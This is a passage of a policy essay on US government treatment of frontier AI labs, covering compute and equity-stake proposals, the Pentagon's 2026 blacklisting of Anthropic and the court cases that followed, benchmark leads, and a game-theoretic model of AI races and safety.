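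That is a technical reason for leaving out closed models such as Claude, but Google, Meta and OpenAI have also released open-weight models. Reflection is far smaller than those companies and still got the role. It does have connections, since its investors include Nvidia and 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The benefit is also limited, because using federal machines for the department's research would not necessarily let Reflection train its commercial models on them, and the other Genesis partners kept their agreements.

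### OpenAI's proposed compute reserve

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 26 May 2026 about a "strategic compute shortage". He argued that the government must secure computing power before it needs it, because frontier models improve within months while data centres take much longer to build. He compared this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stock.

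Lehane's main example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because it was already there, the laboratory could use OpenAI's o3 model for national security research as soon as the model became available. He wanted more machines like Venado, dedicated to security work and under government control. He also cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI, and argued that a single funding request would not solve the problem.

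Lehane didn't name a sum in the letter or ask Congress to set the machines aside for OpenAI. A government-owned data centre could run several labs' models. He also wrote about running models rather than training them, so the reserve would do little to help OpenAI build a better model than Google's.

OpenAI might still gain more than some competitors if agencies bought their own machines, because it could sell to them without going through a competitor's cloud. Google and Microsoft can sell an agency both the model and the cloud it runs on, whereas OpenAI has relied mainly on rented capacity. The details of the purchase would matter, because a machine designed around one lab's software would be awkward for the others to use.

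### The argument over a federal backstop

Six months earlier, on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had caused trouble for the company by saying at a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance its chips. A backstop is a government guarantee to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, which lets the borrower borrow more cheaply. Friar later said that the word had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

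Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had "at least 5 major frontier model companies" and that others would replace any that failed. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that governments should not pick winners. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. In late October OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres and servers, but the extended credit would have been open to any developer.

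Any rivals that lobbied against a federal backstop for OpenAI had about a day to do so before Sacks rejected the idea. He said no single lab was indispensable. By that reasoning, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI were protected from a government rescue of OpenAI because they were good enough to replace it. That protection would weaken if three of them fell far behind, however many lobbyists they employed. It also applies only when one lab fails, because officials could not count on the others to fill the gap if a collapse in AI investment threatened several at once.

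### Talks about public shareholdings

In 2025, Altman began pitching the administration on a public stake in AI companies. The Miami Herald reported that even the early version called for several companies to donate shares to start a fund.

Trump took up the idea on 5 June 2026, telling reporters that the public could become partners in the AI boom. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible targets. Supporters in the industry had in mind stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Trump also claimed to be discussing a partnership with the main AI companies. Four people told the Washington Examiner that this surprised some of the leading firms (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*).

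His own officials had different plans for the shares. Semafor reported that Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children created by a 2025 tax law, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta gave the idea "a cold shoulder", and most of the industry apart from OpenAI was very hard to persuade. One AI lobbyist doubted that even the companies that had praised the idea would make a real effort to carry it out.

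A more specific proposal emerged in July. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of each leading American AI company. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend. OpenAI's stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government* (Asianet Newsable) reports that Altman had discussed the idea with Trump, Lutnick, Bessent and Senator Bernie Sanders.

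Giving up the same percentage would cost some companies more than others. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, 5 per cent of the company was worth about $87.5 billion, roughly twice OpenAI's figure in the July report. Meta and Microsoft are larger businesses, and AI models are only one part of each. If the plan covered the parent companies, their shareholders would also be giving up part of products such as Instagram and Windows. That alone could explain the cool response to the plan, even if no company was worried about favouritism.

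If Microsoft and Meta refused to give up shares while OpenAI handed over 5 per cent, the government would own part of one leading lab and none of its main competitors, which is the outcome the deterrence claim rules out. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, so the government would have a financial incentive to help such a company grow. OpenAI's rivals would be safer if they all joined the scheme or blocked it.

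So far the government has not had to choose one AI developer over another for an ownership stake. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump said he would not nationalise the frontier labs, but answered "I might" when asked about taking shares, according to The Next Web's *Trump tells TIME the US might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company.

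Trump cited Intel as his model and said the government had made about $60 billion on it. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the holding's market value peaked at $61 billion and then fell to roughly $41 billion. The government had bought it for $8.9 billion, so its gain was about $52 billion at the peak and about $32 billion after the fall, both less than Trump claimed.

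The Intel deal would be hard to repeat with an AI lab. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* explains that the government paid for its stake with grants and other support that Intel had been promised but had not yet received. The government got 9.9 per cent of the company, but no board seat or special right to information. Leading labs have no comparable grants to convert. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he didn't expect AI companies to pay normal dividends for a very long time.

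By December Trump had turned to Nvidia, whose board had reinstated Huang after he intervened. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* relays a Semafor report that Trump was weighing a government stake in the company. He had said in late November that he would have "loved" one but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* reports that Nvidia had not received a proposal and that it was unclear how the government would pay for the shares. Trump also personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

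A government stake in Nvidia would affect the labs indirectly. Nvidia earns more when many developers compete to buy its chips, so the government would have a reason to keep several developers in business. But Google designs its own chips and hardly needs Nvidia's, so the government might be less generous to Google.

### Should the public own AI labs?

The arguments over these proposals are mostly about wealth, free speech and economic freedom. The proposals also matter for favouritism, because some versions of public ownership would cover the whole industry while others would single out one or two labs.

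Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act is the most far-reaching plan for the industry as a whole. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Sanders argues that the public should own a direct share of the industry. The government would also use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful. Because the tax would apply to all the largest companies, it would not initially favour one of them. But a government with half the votes at several labs could merge them or divide up their work, and the labs would no longer be independent enough to resist.

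Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders would nationalise only OpenAI and Anthropic, and only if investors gave up on them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while free competitors are only slightly behind. The two companies might therefore fail as businesses even though many people find their products useful. Under their proposal, the government could run the companies' research like a national laboratory and their data centres like a public utility. Pay would fall to civil service levels, and staff who objected could leave.

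The plan avoids the biggest practical obstacle to nationalisation, the price, because a failed lab would be cheap to buy. Google, Meta and xAI might not object if the state took over two weakened competitors and their best researchers became available to hire. But investors have not given up on Anthropic, and civil service pay would make its researchers even more likely to leave for Google.

The main objection to government stakes comes from free-market groups. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue that a government with shares in an AI company would hesitate to enforce rules that lowered the shares' value and might favour the company when buying software. They expect newer firms to suffer most. They also doubt that any stake would be voluntary, since the companies depend on the government for contracts,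 permits and antitrust decisions. They cite their colleague Ilya Somin, who considers Bernie Sanders's tax an unconstitutional taking of property without compensation.

The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, compares public ownership with the old regulation of airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board set fares and routes, and came to protect existing airlines so thoroughly that Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran it in the late 1970s, concluded that it had to be abolished. R Street also quotes Sacks's warning that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that is already under way.

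R Street's most recent example is US Steel, in which the government holds a "golden share" with veto rights. The administration used it to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. This is good evidence that officials will use a stake for political ends, but weaker evidence of favouritism, because the company bore the cost. If a lab sold the government a stake in the hope of special treatment, officials might then dictate where it builds its data centres.

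Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, acknowledges most of the dangers of public stakes but thinks small ones could work. He would put them in a separate fund with limited or no voting rights, and forbid any special treatment in procurement, antitrust or liability. He adds that a company might offer shares because a small stake could cost it less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. His safeguards answer the Cato critics in principle, but they would need a law to bind a president, and the administration has acquired its existing stakes without one.

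### Why the government has shared

Sharing is what the deterrence claim predicts, but four other explanations predict it too.

Fear of depending on one supplier is a more convincing explanation for the classified network deals than for the civilian ones. The Pentagon added suppliers just as its relationship with its only frontier supplier broke down, and gave avoiding vendor lock-in as a reason. An office worker in a civilian agency who loses access to one chatbot can easily use another.

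Procurement law explains the civilian deals better than the Pentagon's. The General Services Administration buys through schedules that any qualified company may apply to join, so it would have needed a reason to leave out a major lab. The law did much less to make the Pentagon divide its 2025 agreements among several companies. Congress requires competition as far as practicable for "other transactions", which include the Pentagon's prototype agreements, but a single competition with one winner would have met that requirement.

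The similarity of the best models matters in nearly every case. Schneier and Sanders describe them as close to commodities, and Sacks made much the same assumption when he rejected a backstop. If an agency can get similar results from four labs, it loses little by using them all and gains bargaining power over each.

Finally, sharing work among several companies has cost the government little. The labs charged civilian agencies almost nothing, three companies offered money to the Genesis Mission, and the Pentagon's four awards were worth at most $800 million in total. No agency had to divide a scarce resource, such as enough compute to train a frontier model. Officials' willingness to share small contracts is therefore poor evidence of how they would divide a large national project.

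There is less evidence of political influence. Musk objected to two benefits for OpenAI and lost both times. Microsoft and Meta showed no interest in giving up shares, but any company could decline that request because the government has no legal power to enforce it. The best case for influence is xAI's place among the Pentagon's suppliers, but it rests on a press report that xAI was added late.

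Officials may also have shared the work because they expected complaints if they did not. After JEDI, Pentagon lawyers would probably have seen the risk of another single award without any lobbying from Google. The public record does not show whether officials were trying to avoid complaints or were just being cautious about suppliers. Internal memos from before the July 2025 awards might point to the first explanation if officials wrote more about lawsuits and angry senators than about outages and prices.

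A lab with a clear technical lead would make a better test. If the government shares among labs because rivals have political weight, it should keep doing so even when one model is much better than the rest. If it shares because the models are similar in quality, officials should start making exceptions for the leader. An early hint of this came in May 2026, when the administration was defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court while, Axios reported, working out how to adopt the company's Mythos model against cyberattacks.

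## The government's actions against Anthropic

In 2026 the Trump administration twice singled out Anthropic, whose model officials most wanted to use against cyberattacks. In February and March it barred the company from defence work after a dispute over military use of its Claude models. In June it put export controls on two of the company's newest models. Penalising one lab favours the rest, so these actions test the deterrence claim harder than the sharing of small contracts does. But some of the firms best placed to object were competitors that stood to gain from the penalties.

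### The contract dispute

The Pentagon had used a government version of Claude since March 2025. The usage policy for that version allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

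In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil website. The Pentagon wanted a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The rule applied to all labs, but only Anthropic refused it.

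Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

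The two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the other as essential to them. The DPA threat was also legally doubtful, because Anthropic had never supplied the Pentagon with Claude free of those two limits and could have refused the order on that ground. Officials did not carry out the DPA threat.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

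Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have cut off most of Anthropic's compute, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by August 2025 and was providing a huge cluster of its own chips for the next Claude models. If the cloud companies had obeyed the ban, the government would have crippled a leading lab without seizing any data centres.

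### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that he had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic.

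OpenAI published only extracts from its contract, so outsiders cannot fully settle whether it got the limits that Anthropic had asked for or limits that merely restated existing law. The first would mean that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic itself, and the second that the Pentagon got what it wanted from a more accommodating supplier. Either way, a rival's willingness to step in made it much easier for Hegseth to punish Anthropic, and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified systems.

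### Talk of nationalisation

The dispute prompted several executives to discuss a government takeover of AI. According to Futurism, Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, told a technology conference that Silicon Valley could not expect to avoid nationalisation if it took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Musk replied "Good point" on social media.

Altman said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He had thought about nationalisation but did not think it very likely on the current path. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, suggested that Altman wanted to avoid nationalisation, and that an agreement with some protections for Americans might relieve the pressure on the industry if other labs signed it too.

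In these remarks, Karp and Altman treated nationalisation as dependent on how the labs behaved and how the technology developed, and did not suggest that Google or Meta would prevent it. But both had their own reasons for saying this. Karp sells software to the military and benefits if labs cooperate with it, while Altman had just signed a contract that many of his employees and customers disliked.

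### The designation's legal effect

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two procurement laws. Neither supported a ban as wide as the one he had posted.

- **The 2010 law** lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system.
- **The 2018 law**, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it.

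The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. Contractors could still use Claude for unrelated customers. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that whether contractors can use Claude for their internal administration depends on the case.

Negotiations continued after the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here", two days after writing the four-page memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

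### The lawsuits

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in a federal district court in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the 2018 law.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | Washington | Three judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
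| 27 August | California | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Washington | The same three judges upheld the 2018-law designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | Washington | The government asked the full court to refuse |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process and misapplied the 2010 law. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, so her ruling did not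 require it to use Claude.

The Washington judges gave more weight to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April they compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges interfering in how the military obtained AI during a conflict. Anthropic had told them it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

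In September the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude, in the sense of the 2018 law, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority distinguished this law from the narrower one in the California case. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because they thought Hegseth had acted over the failed negotiations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

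Anthropic has a permanent injunction against the wider measures, but the ban on its products in Pentagon work remains in force. The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. Full appeals courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to grant this one because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

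If the September ruling stands, a future administration could favour one developer without naming it. Every lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so almost any of them could qualify as a risk under the majority's reading. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the 2018 law could now reach American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. If officials excluded all but one lab on these grounds, that lab would get the work. They would still have to justify each exclusion, but the judges gave Hegseth a good deal of deference when he justified Anthropic's.

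### The June export controls

The second episode came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Customers lost access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, for about 18 days.

Government officials told Anthropic they believed they had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, they gave no evidence or details. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Parts of the record are classified, so it is hard to judge who was right.

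Trump put Commerce Secretary Lutnick in charge of the controls. Semafor reported that three officials met senior Anthropic staff on the Monday after the Commerce Department imposed the controls: Jeffrey Kessler, a commerce undersecretary; Chris Fall, who heads the department's AI testing centre; and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It is unclear whether Anthropic got Fable 5 back by fixing the weakness, convincing officials that it was minor or accepting new conditions.

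The voluntary review that Trump ordered on 2 June did not stop officials from restricting an Anthropic model within weeks, although the company had already judged it fit for release. The officials used a different legal power, so they did not break the order's terms.

The June controls applied only to Anthropic, but this may not show favouritism towards other labs. Officials cited a specific way round Fable's safeguards, and OpenAI's model may not have had the same weakness. If capability had been the reason, the controls would have been unequal treatment, because Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of the earlier Mythos model. A fair comparison would need to look at how the government responded to a similar flaw in a model from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

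### What the large firms did

Most of the evidence about the other firms comes from the contract dispute. A dash in the table means that no action is publicly known.

| Firm | Relationship to Anthropic | Public position | Court briefs | Classified work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Investor and supplier | Kept offering Claude outside defence work | Through a trade group | Agreement in May |
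| Google | Investor, supplier and rival | Kept offering Claude outside defence work | Through a trade group | Agreement in May |
| Microsoft | Investor, supplier and rival | Kept offering Claude outside defence work | Its own brief in California | Agreement in May |
| OpenAI | Rival | Opposed the designation | – | Agreement in February |
| xAI | Rival | Musk attacked Anthropic | – | Agreement in February |
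| Meta | Rival | – | Through a trade group | – |

The three cloud companies protected their businesses by continuing to sell Claude. Many of their customers use it, and Hegseth's ban would have forced the companies to choose between those customers and the Pentagon. Microsoft went furthest by asking the California court in March to temporarily block the designation. It sells far more to the Pentagon than Anthropic does, so it risked annoying an important customer.

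Four trade associations filed a joint brief in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has Amazon, Google and Meta among its members. Companies can oppose the government through a trade group without signing their names, but the group's brief does not show how strongly any one member supports its position. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities, but their employers did not join it.

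The associations were mainly defending government contractors in general. In a brief that Lin quoted, they complained of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that officials could treat their other members the same way without warning. Rivals could share this concern even if they were happy to see Anthropic lose business. It would give them less reason to object if the government favoured one lab through an ordinary award that threatened nobody else's contracts.

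Private lobbying is harder to trace. News outlets reported in March that investors had contacted people in the administration to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The contacts did not stop the designation, and there is no reliable account of what the investors asked for.

OpenAI publicly opposed the designation while taking on work that Anthropic had lost. A lab can want its competitor's contract without wanting the government to have the power to blacklist labs. But OpenAI probably helped Hegseth more by taking the contract than it helped Anthropic by objecting. Olson's theory of collective action predicts this, because OpenAI would share the benefit of successfully defending Anthropic with every other lab but keep the contract revenue for itself.

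On 30 September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future military technology, with Musk as one of three co-leaders under Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports that three watchdog groups have sued over the panel's secrecy and possible conflicts of interest. Musk's appointment came seven months after the designation, so it cannot explain the designation, but it gives the head of a competing lab a chance to influence which technologies the Pentagon wants next.

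A warning that Amazon's cloud division reportedly gave officials may have helped start the Fable episode. Amazon may simply have been reporting a security problem, as a responsible supplier should. Even so, Anthropic could not count on its largest backer to protect it from the government. Much less is known about what the other large firms did during the suspension.

### Why Anthropic survived

Anthropic survived both episodes and remained a frontier AI developer. Political weight may not have protected a lab that lacked the president's favour, but investors and customers may have limited the damage, or the courts and the government's need for the technology may have done so.

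The president's hostility best explains why the Pentagon went beyond cancelling a contract. It could have switched suppliers quietly, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Instead, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and cut it off from the whole government. In his memo, Amodei blamed the company's failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation. He was not neutral, but Lin reached a similar conclusion about retaliation for the company's speech, though the Washington majority did not.

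The government's actions against Anthropic are only a partial test of political influence, because Anthropic had much less of it than Google or Meta. It spent far less than either on lobbying in 2025, and its leaders had no comparable friendship with the president. The case shows that rich investors cannot always protect a lab, but not that Trump could treat Google the same way. When Musk quarrelled with Trump in 2025, officials found that they could not do without SpaceX's rockets. The Pentagon, by contrast, could replace Claude for most purposes, because several other labs had comparable models.

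Pressure from investors and customers may explain why the widest ban never took full effect. Hegseth's post of 27 February covered all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the formal notices a few days later covered only certain defence work, before any judge had ruled. Pressure from the cloud companies might have caused the change, or Pentagon lawyers might have realised that the statutes did not authorise a wider boycott. Drafts of the notices from those days would help to distinguish between these explanations.

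Customers helped Anthropic more by continuing to pay than by complaining to officials. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stayed fully in force. Its revenue nevertheless held up, and its listing raised $81.3 billion in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

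The courts' clearest effect was on the government-wide ban. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies had begun removing Claude within days of Trump's post, and Lin's March injunction restored the position before the ban. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that many federal agencies were using Claude in some way by September. But the courts have not restored Anthropic's defence business, and they played no known part in the return of Fable 5.

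Officials kept making exceptions because the government needed Anthropic's technology. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get round the designation.

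On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", but in May he had described Anthropic's Mythos model as a separate national security matter because it was good at finding and fixing software flaws. Officials apparently wanted Anthropic's help where its model was hard to replace, and excluded the company where OpenAI, Google or xAI could do the work.

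## Effects on competition among US labs

Because Anthropic survived, at least five US companies were training frontier models in late 2026. If the government keeps treating them roughly alike, compute will stay divided among several owners, no lab will get far ahead, and each will set its pace by what its rivals might release next. The argument over favouritism is therefore partly about safety, because a lab that stops to test a model may fall behind.

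### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. These were the longest leads:

| Model | Lab | Took the lead | Days at the top |
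|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

Labs keep the lead for longer than individual models do, because a lab's new model often overtakes its own previous one. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row, first with o1-mini and then with o1. By Epoch AI's scores, it also seems to have led from December 2025 to at least June 2026 with a series of models.

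That second lead was very thin. These are Epoch AI's scores for a recent model from each of the five labs:

| Lab | Model | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 154.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April 2026 | 148.9 |

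In June 2026, the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores was far smaller than Epoch AI's margin of error, so an official who wanted to back the best lab would have had no good way to choose between them. Google, Meta and xAI, whose political weight is supposed to prevent favouritism, were further behind, and xAI's model scored below the eight-month-old GPT-5. The order may have changed since, as all five labs release models often.

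When leads are this short, a brief government delay can affect who is ahead. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 lasted more than a third of the median lead. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers. Officials had decided that the model had capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. This makes it less likely that they restricted Fable 5 to help OpenAI.

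### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. It works like this:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which can be anything from 0 to µ with equal probability.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
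4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

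Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains ε × se/µ. But it has also made a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

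s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. It rises as more teams join:

| Teams | Risk when µ = 1 and e = 1 | Risk if enmity halves or µ doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
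| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Real labs know a good deal about each other, partly from public benchmarks. When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it sets its safety level s according to its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would cut its own precautions and overtake it. At e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with a lead of 0.5 and 90 per cent with a lead of 0.1. Averaged over all possible capabilities with µ = 1, the risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

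In this version, a government could make the leading lab safer by widening its lead, even if every rival stayed in the race. This would not help if favouring the lab raised enmity in the same proportion as the lead.

More teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win against more rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

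These percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on several strong assumptions:

- **The race has one winner.** In practice, labs have overtaken each other repeatedly and stayed in business. If second place is still worth a lot, a lab has less reason to gamble.
- **Only the winner can cause a disaster.** A trailing lab could also lose control of a model. Extra labs would then add more risk than the model implies.
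- **Safety always costs speed.** Customers may prefer a reliable model, in which case a lab could gain by being careful.
- **All teams feel the same enmity.** Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would lose less from Anthropic's success than Meta would.
- **Nobody regulates the teams.** A rule that set a minimum s for all of them would stop the race to cut safety at that level.

### One project or several

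Armstrong and colleagues suggest that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the arguments for and against a full merger. It finds the answer very unclear but leans against merging.

The first argument for a single project is that no US lab would have to cut corners to beat another. Each additional project also adds a chance that somebody builds something dangerous. Forethought replies that teams inside one project can race too, and that regulation could restrain several labs at once. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives labs a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. But Forethought concedes that regulation might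 fail, since good rules are hard to write for such a new kind of risk.

The second argument for a single project is security, because it would have fewer systems to defend and the government could give it the best protection available. But the government could also protect several labs, or require them to meet the same standard. A single project would also attract more determined spies, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller labs combined.

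The third argument is that a merged project could slow down more easily. Pooled compute could lengthen the US lead over China, and the project could spend the extra months on safety before building its most dangerous systems. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. That lead may have shrunk. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* says the Chinese model Kimi K3, released in summer 2026, has reached frontier-level performance.

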